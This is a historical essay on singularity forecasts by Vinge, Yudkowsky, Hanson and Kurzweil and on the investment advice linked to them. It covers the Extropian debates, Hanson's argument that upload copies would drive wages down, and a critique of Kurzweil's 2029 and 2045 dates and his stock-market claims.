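The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea, so he organized a discussion of Vinge's version, described in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and in September 1998 anyone could join a two-week debate on the email list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

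They argued first about the word "unknowable". Vinge had told *Wired* in 1995 that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to a database at Elon University that records the interview. Hanson objected that a creature with human-level understanding could understand more advanced minds at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. He also complained that the word stopped intelligent people from thinking about the subject, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used it that way.

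Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part much like ours and extraordinarily good intuition. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

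In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list, the programmer Hal Finney argued that less intelligent creatures can still get right the few things they need to know about more intelligent ones. Butterflies know nothing of human society but successfully avoid people, and ants and cockroaches do well in our houses. Similarly, a chess beginner can predict that Deep Blue will win. For someone saving for the future, one of the things to predict might be whether more intelligent beings will respect property.

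Hanson also read Vinge as saying that progress gets faster as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in economic growth. Even if the claim were true, nobody could derive a date from it without knowing how much a given increase in processor speed accelerates progress.

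Finney answered that computers might so far have supplied too little of the world's total thinking power to matter, but would supply more than human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that the economy might then double every two years, but he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Even that rate, about 41% a year, would upset any household's financial plans almost as thoroughly as a change that took a month, though it would leave more time to react.

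Vinge divided the future into three broad cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, later defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff the change comes very quickly. Asked to bet, which he called "really foolish", he ranked a very hard takeoff from networks of many small computers as most likely. The second most likely was no singularity, because nobody learns to manage complex software. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into a global organism.

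Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his opinions about how soon and how fast. Hanson's own paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), used historical growth to estimate that a switch to much faster economic growth was roughly a century and a half away.

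His complaint was fair, because Vinge's two points include neither 2005 nor 2030, and almost anyone who expects AI to succeed could accept them. Someone deciding how much to save needed the parts of the forecast that Vinge had not defended. The ranking does at least show that Vinge took seriously the possibility that there would be no singularity, which readers of the 1993 abstract could easily miss.

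### Yudkowsky's dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was much more definite. His essay *Staring into the Singularity* described the speed explosion that Chalmers later analysed, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last.

Yudkowsky estimated when the singularity would begin by comparing current computing speeds with an estimate of the brain's processing power. The version of his essay that the blogger Laurel Papworth quoted gives 2021. The version Hanson quoted in 1998 has computers reaching human equivalence around 2035. If speed doubles every two years, the 14-year gap corresponds to a 128-fold difference in the inputs, and estimates of the brain's power varied by more than that. Yudkowsky also had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he called that year a target. His guess was the same as Vinge's, 2005 to 2030.

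Hanson criticized the argument for tying the pace of computer improvement to the amount of thinking available. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time for computer hardware had not fallen to match. If the number of hardware researchers was what mattered, doubling it should halve the doubling time, but he doubted that it would. Solomonoff's equations depend on the same assumption. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. That feedback had produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason for the growth to become explosive.

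Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the doublings as an illustration. They left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, so he considered them pessimistic. His real reason for expecting a singularity was that "I, personally, think I can do it." Given hardware equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, he thought he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years. With a substantial fraction of the existing Internet instead, he thought it would take about ten years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

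Counting from 1998, the slower version ends by about 2009. Nobody gave him the resources, so the prediction was never directly tested. But its only support was one person's confidence in a plan he had not carried out.

Yudkowsky (2021) later rejected the method behind his own forecasts of 2021 and 2035. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but almost nobody knows the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to make a predicted date unreliable. He was criticising Moravec, but the objection applies equally to Vinge's use of the hardware trend and to Yudkowsky's own dates.

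### If no singularity came

Vinge (2007) returned to the possibility of failure in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He said a singularity made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, but if it wasn't coming, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

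He called the early years of such a future the "Age of Failed Dreams". Programmers never work out how to use their machines' increasing power, and large software projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers then stop paying for better chips, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law ends for lack of demand, possibly long before chips reach any physical limit. Data storage improves for longest, so people have superb entertainment and huge databases that they can't properly use.

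In one scenario for 2040, "nerds in old-folks homes" wander about asking where the singularity is. A reader who was 30 in 1993 would be 77 by then and would need a way to pay for a retirement home.

He sketched three scenarios for the longer run. In the first, the nuclear powers return to threatening each other with total destruction and eventually carry out the threat. In the second, a golden age, the population falls peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared this was much more plausible than the golden age.

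His advice was again for humanity as a whole. He wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone, and said that the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, first had to fall at least tenfold. He also recommended research into longer life, because he thought people who expected to be alive in 500 years would naturally plan that far ahead.

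## The first financial advice: Hanson and the Extropians, 1994 to 2006

In 1994, Robin Hanson, the economist who later organized the discussion of Vinge's forecast, published what may be the earliest advice to individuals on how to invest for a change of this kind in *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropians. He wrote it midway through his first year of graduate school in economics, after nine years of AI research.

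### Who the Extropians were

Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student, renamed himself Max More as a reminder to keep improving. In Los Angeles in 1988, he and a fellow graduate student who wrote as T. O. Morrow started publishing *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, puts the first print run at 50 copies. The two founders used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Extropians hoped to overcome limits including ageing and death. An email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994, with Moravec as the main speaker.

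*The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), a critical study of the movement, cites a 2002 poll of Extropians. More than 80% were men, and more than half were under 30. On average they expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, though 21% expected no such event. More (1997) had insisted that the group's principles never included libertarian politics, but in the poll 56% of those who answered called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

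The Extropians were interested in money from early on. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), the institute's prospectus, said the magazine covered which technologies and industries would "take off" and so offer good investments and jobs. The magazine's young readers had a lot to lose if Hanson was right, because their wealth was mostly future pay.

### Why copying workers would cut wages

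An upload is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that engineers might make one before anyone could write human-level AI. They would need a good model of how each small part of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to its neighbours, and a way to record the state and connections of every part in one person's head. They would not need to understand how the whole brain thinks, just as programmers can move a program to a new type of computer without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in.

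A factory could then make copies of an experienced worker as fast as it could build the hardware, and each copy would need no upbringing or schooling. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. The copy would borrow money to buy her own computer and body, and repay the loan from her fees. The lawyer would agree if the fees covered the repayments and left the copy enough for a life the lawyer considered worth living.

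If the loan and the electricity cost $5,000 a year, and the lawyer would accept another $5,000 to live on, then another copy is worth making as long as contract lawyers earn more than $10,000. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers fees a little, so copying continues until pay falls to about $10,000. Hanson pointed out that this would happen even if only a few uploads were willing to live like this, provided there were still too many of them to agree among themselves to keep fees up. Human lawyers would have to match the new rate or leave the profession.

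Uploads would move into other trades too. If no upload was trained for a job, investors could lend a copy the money to learn it. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack ordinary bodies. He didn't expect pay to recover later, because lenders would look for capable people willing to work for very little, and copies of those people would soon make up most of the workforce.

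Total wealth would rise because many more workers would be producing things. Lenders would collect much of the uploads' pay as loan repayments, and the owners of land, buildings and companies would sell to a much larger economy. A person who owned some of everything could stop working and still get "richer and richer".

All this assumes that uploads repay their loans and leave other people's property alone. Hanson suggested that lenders could turn away any upload if another copy of the same original had deliberately defaulted. To explain why uploads might not seize property, he noted that short people could kill all the tall people but don't, because they live with them, trade with them and have close friends among them. He therefore wanted uploads to be integrated into society as fully as possible. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because short people don't outnumber tall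 people a thousand to one or move 260 times as fast, as the tiny uploads in one of his examples do.

### What he told readers to do

Hanson addressed his advice to anyone who thought that they, or people they cared about, might live to see uploads. He advised them to diversify, so that a large fall in wages would hurt them less. He suggested mutual funds, real estate, and looking for ways to trade a fraction of their future wages for other kinds of wealth. He advised those who couldn't diversify to consider saving more. In a footnote, he added that the same strategy is right if AI comes before uploads. He gave no date and no amounts.

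Suppose that wages fall to 10% of their former value and assets triple. If *a* is the fraction of a person's total wealth that is in assets, and the rest is human capital, each dollar of wealth turns into

0.1(1 − *a*) + 3*a*

dollars. That comes to more than one dollar only if *a* is above 0.9/2.9, or about 31%. The table applies this to four people.

| | Human capital | Assets | Total before | Total after |
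|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger worker | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $700,000 |
| Younger worker who has sold a fifth of her future wages | $800,000 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,280,000 |
| Older worker | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | $1,530,000 |
| Worker with no assets | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $60,000 |

The younger worker has only 17% of her wealth in assets, so she loses $500,000 even though her savings do very well, while the older worker nearly doubles his wealth. The threshold depends heavily on how much assets rise: it is 47% if they only double and 9% if they increase tenfold. The younger worker's assets would have to grow five and a half times for her to break even.

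The second row shows why Hanson put diversification ahead of saving. Our younger worker could get past the threshold at once by exchanging about $172,000 of future pay for shares. Saving that much at $15,000 a year would take more than eleven years without investment returns. Hardly anyone could make such an exchange in 1994, but Hanson hoped new financial institutions would make it possible. Buyers have reason to be wary, because someone who has sold a fifth of her pay has less reason to work hard. A buyer who also expects uploads will offer very little for her future pay. The trade is therefore most useful to a believer while most investors are sceptics.

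Real estate is a less obvious choice. It doesn't depend on the owner's wages, but in Hanson's scenario billions of tiny uploads could live and work in a single high-rise, so they would not need suburban houses. He also complained that tax laws already encouraged people to put too much of their wealth into property.

### The same argument with AI

Hanson's later paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts the argument into equations that cover both AI and uploads. While intelligent machines are expensive, computers do only the few jobs that suit them best and make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise with the economy. Once machine workers cost less than human ones, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

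Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. At that rate, wages lose 90% of their value in under seven years, which leaves very little time for someone who starts saving only when her pay begins to drop. Output in his example had been growing by 4.3% a year, but then grows by about 45% a year, doubling roughly every 18 months.

Human incomes can still rise quickly in this model if people keep a fixed fraction of all capital. That is hard when capital is growing explosively, because a person who spends all the income from her shares will own a shrinking fraction of the total. The model also allows for an exception to the fall in wages. If customers especially valued being served by a human and kept spending a fixed part of their income on such services, human wages would rise along with the economy.

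Hanson refined the advice in posts to the Extropians' email list. In July 1998 the investor Peter McCluskey wrote there that he couldn't identify with enough confidence any profession that would still pay well once uploads were common. He thought explaining the advantages of saving a lot was more promising. Hanson (1998) replied that people could buy the kinds of capital that an early upload economy would need most, and could insure themselves explicitly against the transition. He didn't name any such assets or any company that sold the insurance.

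By March 2000 Hanson was more cautious about shares. Even if he knew that explosive growth would come within ten years, he wrote, he wouldn't choose shares over other investments for that reason alone (Hanson 2000). Share dividends were then about 3% of American national income, and the choice depended on whether that fraction would rise or fall during the explosion. Price, which his 1994 advice had not mentioned, also mattered, because an overpriced share is a bad investment however good the future is.

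### The investment groups of 1997

Other Extropians wanted to get rich from the technologies they expected. Max More (1997) wrote in May that a few members in Southern California had been meeting to discuss investments. He thought every Extropian should be able to answer the taunt "If you're so smart, how come you're not rich?" by pointing to a portfolio.

In *Extropy Investing Group*, Natasha Vita-More (1997) described an October meeting to which she had brought a list of ten mutual funds. Some of those present had invested successfully for years and others had no investments, but everyone agreed that they had to start putting money aside. One technology fund the group looked at had gained 88% in a year, and she regretted not owning it. In December another member, Brian Fritz (1997), proposed in *Extropian Fund?* that the institute start its own mutual fund. He asked who would be better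 qualified to manage members' money "on the eve of singularity".

Ramez Naam, who worked at Microsoft, offered the most detailed plan. Naam (1997) suggested choosing a young industry that might grow enormously over the next twenty years, such as biotechnology, space exploration or nanotechnology, which aims to build things atom by atom. The investor would identify the 10 to 20 market leaders, drop any that seemed close to collapse, favour those with good researchers and patents, and divide the money among about ten of them. The investor would then keep the shares for a decade or two, trading as little as possible.

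Holding on to investments also postpones tax, a benefit that doesn't depend on any forecast. If an investment grows by 10% a year and the investor pays 30% of each year's gain in tax, a dollar becomes $3.87 after twenty years. If he instead pays 30% of the total gain when he sells, it becomes $5.01.

Naam also wrote that he had found it "fairly straightforward" to make 40% a year over about five years. At that rate, $10,000 grows to about $54,000 in five years and more than $8 million in twenty, so nobody should have expected such returns to last.

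When another member asked for names, Naam (1997) recommended Microsoft, Intel, Compaq, Dell, IBM, Sun, Netscape and Oracle. He had picked leaders in the industry he worked in, rather than young companies in nanotechnology or space, and several of them had already made their shareholders rich. Dell had risen 2,200% in five years, and Microsoft had risen what he called a "comparatively measly" 500%, or about 43% a year. He warned that the whole market had been unusually strong, that growth shares benefit most from such markets, and that the strategy would probably bring some years of losses. Other companies later bought Netscape, Compaq and Sun.

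An employee of a software company who buys software shares makes his savings depend on the same industry as his job. This could work well in Hanson's scenario, because the owners of the technology gain when the workers lose. But in an ordinary industry slump, he might lose his job just as his shares collapse.

Hal Finney didn't think a promising technology was necessarily a good investment. When somebody recommended investing in nanotechnology in May 1997, Finney (1997) answered that he didn't know which companies would count. A prediction market at the time put the arrival of nanoscale robot arms and circuits at around 2025, so he thought nanotechnology might be a good investment in twenty years. He warned that Extropians were easily seduced by "sexy sounding technology". He also recalled that the software company Autodesk had lost a lot of money on Xanadu, an ambitious hypertext project,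 before returning to its main business.

### Was the market a bubble?

Yudkowsky (1997), then eighteen, objected to everything on Naam's list. He noted that Microsoft was trading at 60 times its annual earnings when investors considered 20 expensive. He wrote that people were buying shares because they expected the price to rise, without expecting dividends, which made the market "a pyramid scheme". He thought it made sense to buy shares only when the company itself received the money, as it does when it first sells them to the public. He regretted that Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, didn't take small investors.

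His worry about the price was reasonable, but 60 times earnings can be fair if profits grow fast enough. If a company's profits rise 40% a year for five years, they grow more than fivefold, and the old price is then only 11 times earnings. The rest of his argument doesn't work, because a second-hand share carries the same right to future profits as a new one, and few people would buy new shares if they could never sell them.

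Hanson also worried about prices. In October 1999 he told the list that he had sold all his American shares, citing the economist Robert Shiller's data showing that shares had done poorly after periods when they were expensive relative to earnings (Hanson 1999). He said he still had "a huge stake" in real estate around Washington, though he later explained that his family had simply wanted a house. Max More (1999) was invested entirely in shares and was up more than 42% for the year. He expected to beat 11.1% a year by picking well-managed technology companies, and offered Hanson a bet on the level of the market in ten years.

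Hanson answered that instead of making a formal bet, each of them could invest according to his own beliefs. He said current prices made sense only if the economy had changed fundamentally, and that investors in 1929 had also found plenty of reasons to think it had. Although More blamed the crash of 1929 and the depression on the Federal Reserve and on tariffs, he accepted Hanson's suggestion. The S&P 500 index of large American companies was lower in October 2009 than in October 1999.

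In late December 1999 the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, closed above 4,000 for the first time. It had gained 84% that year. More (1999), in *Tech stocks set records*, asked whether this might be a sign of accelerating progress. He didn't expect the gains to keep accelerating, but was "pretty bullish" about technology shares for 2000. Yudkowsky (1999) answered that the singularity would come when somebody created greater-than-human intelligence, and that graphs were only tools for predicting when, so he could infer nothing about share prices from his belief in a singularity. He had been expecting a crash "any day now since 1994".

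Yudkowsky added that productivity hadn't improved by anywhere near 80% that year. More replied that shares had returned about 11% a year for fifty years, and productivity had never grown that fast. He was right that the two needn't match, since shareholders also receive dividends and profits can grow faster than the economy for a while, but that doesn't explain an 84% rise in one year. More also pointed out that Yudkowsky had been wrong for five years, and bet that he would be wrong for another. More thought it would be a pity if people who understood technological trends so well failed to build wealth from them.

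The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, fell 39% over that year, and by October 2002 had lost more than three-quarters of its peak value. It was still almost 50% above its level at the end of 1994, so someone who sold when Yudkowsky first expected a crash would have done worse than someone who held through the actual crash. Yudkowsky had already conceded that a crash would not "reflect any wisdom" on his part after he had predicted one for so many years. He was only twenty, so he wasn't planning to invest soon. In the same post he wondered whether any economy could cope with the enormous productivity of AI or nanotechnology without leaving everyone unemployed or concentrating power in a few hands, and he did not yet see a solution.

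### Hughes and the people without shares

James Hughes, the critic of the Extropians' politics, took up that problem in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, where he called Hanson's upload scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and protested on the email list of the World Transhumanist Association, a more politically mixed group. The two argued for several weeks, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published an edited transcript.

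Hughes thought most people would have little confidence that they would be better off once electronic workers had made their labour nearly worthless. He included himself, although he owned mutual funds. He asked Hanson to consider the billions of people living on a few dollars a day, who could hardly follow advice to buy shares. He wanted a form of social security "more egalitarian and universal than stock ownership", such as a guaranteed basic income. He also said he would welcome a plan to give mutual fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries.

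Hanson replied that he had set out to predict what would happen in a lightly regulated economy, as economists usually do first, and had never opposed redistribution. In 1994 he had written that politicians would do better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban uploading. But he had presented the tax as a fallback in case voters forced politicians to act, and he preferred that people diversify beforehand.

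The earlier example suggests how much a government would have to redistribute. If human capital makes up 60% of all wealth, close to the World Bank's estimate, and loses nine-tenths of its value while other assets triple, total wealth rises by 26%. Hanson was right that everyone could come out ahead. But the losses on human capital equal 54% of the original total and the gains on other assets 80%, so a government would have to take about two-thirds of the owners' gains to make up the losses in full. Hughes had the better argument about people with no assets, because few of them could avoid those losses by investing. They would first need spare income or a buyer for their future wages.

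Hanson then asked who should pay and who should receive. A person could be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied rarely or often, which makes eight classes. An upload with a million copies might be very poor if a government counted each copy separately and very rich if it counted them together. A tax on uploads to support unemployed humans would take from individuals who had far less than those humans. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". He later admitted that how to count copies was a serious question, and suggested a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies. The difficulty is much smaller if the workers are AI systems with no needs of their own, because a tax on their output then falls on their owners.

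Hughes also favoured limits on copying and laws to protect uploads' working conditions. Hanson doubted that any government could enforce a high wage. He imagined a businessman who needs 10,000 workers when an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year, but he could run 10,000 hidden copies of himself for $10,000, and none of them would complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer capable of running uploads, in every country. Hanson concluded that this would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

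## Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045, and how he derived them

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to general readers by predicting that machines would match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. At 17 he built a computer that composed music. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) credits him with a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, a synthesizer that sounds like a piano, and early speech recognition.

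Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school because he gets his dates by extending curves. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people can say useful things about life after the singularity, so he also makes economic forecasts in his books.

### Four books

Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) during the 1980s and ended it with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he recalled that he had found it difficult to look further ahead.

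*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave the date 2029. Kurzweil recalls that the date caused alarm and that Stanford University held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it. By his account, the attendees agreed that the prediction would come true but thought it would take a hundred years. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a magazine profile, announced a sequel for the following year, but that book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out in 2005. It added the date 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* followed in June 2024 and kept both dates, as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports.

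Kurzweil has changed what he expects on those dates more than he has changed the dates. For 2029, he has sometimes predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a conversation by text and can't tell the machine from a person. At other times he has predicted an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). The second is a much harder test, since a machine could talk convincingly about plumbing without being able to fix a pipe.

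In 2005, he predicted that by 2045 each year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence. He now says people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by merging with machines. These are different quantities, so the smaller number doesn't necessarily mean he has lowered his forecast.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's general theory is that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies tools for the next. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expects it to speed up too. Cells took billions of years to appear and human beings a few million, while the World Wide Web took only a few years.

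Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. By then another technology is usually ready to take over, and the successive S-curves together form one long exponential. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and to start building circuits in three dimensions.

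Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century machines by how much computing power each provided per $1,000. Computing power per dollar grew exponentially, and the rate of growth also increased. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

He explained this with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* annual spending on computing. Kurzweil assumed that

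V = aW and dW/dt = bNV,

where a and b are constants. Together they give

d(ln V)/dt = abN.

If spending stays constant, *V* grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, that percentage also grows exponentially, and *V* follows what Kurzweil calls a double exponential. Unlike Solomonoff's model, this one has no infinity point, because spending grows at a steady rate regardless of *V*. Kurzweil accepts that nothing in his forecast becomes infinite, and says that progress will only look infinite to people with unenhanced minds.

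The second equation is the doubtful one because it assumes that doubling the world's computing doubles the speed at which people learn to build better computers. If they needed four times the computing to learn twice as fast, each doubling of *V* would take longer than the last with constant spending.

Kurzweil also extrapolated far beyond his data. In the formula he fitted to them, computing power per dollar rises by about 14 powers of ten between 1900 and 2000, and by almost 17 more by 2049. He was therefore forecasting more growth in about 50 years than his data showed over the previous 100.

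Kurzweil applied the same idea to progress in general. He wrote that if its rate doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. You can reproduce his figure by giving each decade the rate it reaches at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. Unlike calculations per dollar, which engineers can measure, progress in general has no unit.

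### How he got to 2029

Kurzweil needed three things for this date: the brain's computing power, the price of computing, and an allowance for software.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023.

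In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) instead asked how much computing a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain. Besides Moravec's estimate from the retina, he used Lloyd Watts's model of hearing. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, needed 10⁸ calculations a second. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

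A personal computer in 2005 could do a little over 10⁹ calculations a second, so it had to improve about ten-millionfold. Kurzweil's chart showed this happening by 2025, after 23 doublings of a little over ten months each. He thought the hardware could arrive sooner, because chips designed for the purpose might be a thousand times as efficient and idle computers on the Internet could contribute another factor of 100 or more. He settled on about 2020 for the hardware and expected the software to take about a decade longer. That gives 2030, close to the date he had already published in 1999.

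Kurzweil's decade for software does not come from a formula. He expected researchers to copy the brain's methods by scanning it in finer and finer detail. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to do this would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He expected such robots by around 2030, about when the software was due to be finished.

### How he got to 2045

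Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would supply 10²⁶ calculations a second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. He didn't call this a singularity, because matching humanity would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence.

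Kurzweil predicted that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. The new machines built each year would then supply 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times the combined capacity of all human brains, so he put the singularity in 2045.

Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold himself. If he had considered a millionfold profound enough, his curve would have given a date about seven years earlier.

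The curve is also very steep. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. The forecast makes more sense if the special chips and idle computers have already raised the 2032 figure to 10²⁰, as Kurzweil thought they probably would, because each doubling then takes about eight months. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every year from 10¹⁶ in 2025, it would not reach 10²⁶ until about 2058.

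### If he was wrong about the brain

Kurzweil argued that his dates hardly depend on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain needs a thousand times as much computing as he thought, he wrote, the singularity will come only about eight years later. The table compares his figures with two steady rates of progress. One is the yearly doubling he described in a speech reported by Fortune. The other is a doubling every 16 months, which expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an outline of the 2024 book, gives for the price of computing.

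| Computing the brain needs, compared with his estimate | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay if computing doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 8 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1 million times | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1 billion times | 21 years | 30 years | 40 years |

A thousandfold error would therefore move 2045 to between 2053 and 2058. It would move 2029 to between 2037 and 2042 if the software still came a decade after the hardware. But with an eight-year delay, 2029 might hardly move if researchers could develop the software without the full hardware, because the hardware Kurzweil expected in 2020 would still be ready by 2028.

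Kurzweil's 2045 date depends more on the doubling rate than on his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. If $1,000 bought 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2025 and the figure doubled every 16 months, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy only about 3,000 times the combined capacity of all human brains. The billionfold level he predicted for 2045 would come in about 2069, unless the world spent far more than a trillion dollars a year.

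### Why he thought shares should triple

Kurzweil began his 2001 essay by promising the reader $40 trillion. He argued that investors expect the economy to keep growing at a fixed rate, but that the growth rate itself doubles about every decade, and that share prices would triple if investors understood this. The world's shares were then worth about $20 trillion, so "you", by which he meant everybody, would be $40 trillion richer. In his 2005 book he raised the figure to $80 trillion.

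A standard formula shows how a small change in expectations could have such a large effect. A share is worth *D*/(*r* − *g*), where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the return investors require, and *g* is the rate at which dividends grow for ever. With a $1 dividend, a required return of 7% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $25. If investors come to expect growth of 5.67%, it is worth $75.

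Kurzweil raised a serious objection to this himself. In a dialogue in the 2005 book, a character speaking from 2048 says that the boost to share prices never came, because once people expected shares to rise quickly, they also discounted future money more heavily. If the required return rises by the same 2.67 percentage points as growth, the share is still worth $25. A character from 2104 replies that prices did rise somewhat, but nowhere near threefold. Kurzweil himself predicted that investors would gradually accept his view, giving the market a strong lift over the following decade.

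Kurzweil greatly overestimated growth. If growth of 3.5% a year in 2001 had doubled every decade, it would have reached 14% by the early 2020s, and actual American growth was far lower. He thought productivity was reaching the steep part of its curve, partly because it grew at an annual rate of 4.6% in the first quarter of 2004, but one quarter is very little evidence. He also argued that official figures miss improvements in quality, and cited an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that would add about one percentage point a year, which is a large correction but still leaves most of the gap.

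Kurzweil's claims about technology itself were better supported. Online sales to consumers grew from $1.8 billion in 1997 to $70 billion in 2002, with no visible effect from the crash in technology shares. He concluded that the boom and bust had happened only in the stock market. But savers had their money in the stock market, and many lost most of it even though the industry they had invested in was growing as fast as they had hoped.

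Kurzweil also expected prices to fall and saw no harm in it. He noted that chip prices had fallen by 40 to 50% a year while the industry's revenue grew by 17% a year for half a century, because customers bought so many more chips. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reissued his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and picked out the section on demand elasticity as the part most relevant to today's debate about AI and growth. If the price of something halves and people buy less than twice as much, they spend less on it in total, and it becomes a smaller part of the economy however fast it improves.

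Kurzweil wrote that by the late 2020s virtual reality would leave "no reason to utilize real offices". Anyone who believed this would have avoided investing in office buildings, though Hanson had recommended real estate in 1994 as a hedge against falling wages.

Some critics feared that only the rich would benefit, but Kurzweil argued that information technology starts out expensive and unreliable and ends up good and almost free. Mobile phones had made most of that change in a decade. The price of HIV drugs had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about $100 in poor countries. He expected the delay between rich and poor people getting a technology to shrink from ten years to two or three by the mid-2020s. But he acknowledged that millions of people had died while rich countries were slow to share HIV drugs.

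Kurzweil seems to have become more worried about jobs. In 2005 he wrote that automation removes jobs at the bottom of the skill ladder and creates better-paid ones at the top. Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026) reports that he now considers an unconditional basic income necessary.

### A hedge fund and hundreds of pills

Kurzweil gave readers little direct advice about investing. In the 2005 dialogue, a woman says she has bought shares in a search-engine company, a fuel-cell company and a maker of sensors that travel through the bloodstream. He warns her that she can't tell from smooth trends which competitors will win, and she replies that this is why she has diversified. Fox extended the argument, concluding that someone who agrees with Kurzweil should buy a fund that covers the whole market or one that specialises in technology.

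Kurzweil started FatKat, a hedge fund that used algorithms to try to beat the market. Fox saw this as evidence that Kurzweil doesn't think coming abundance makes saving pointless. The fund is weak evidence of his confidence in 2045, though, because a fund that finds mispriced shares can make money whether or not there is a singularity.

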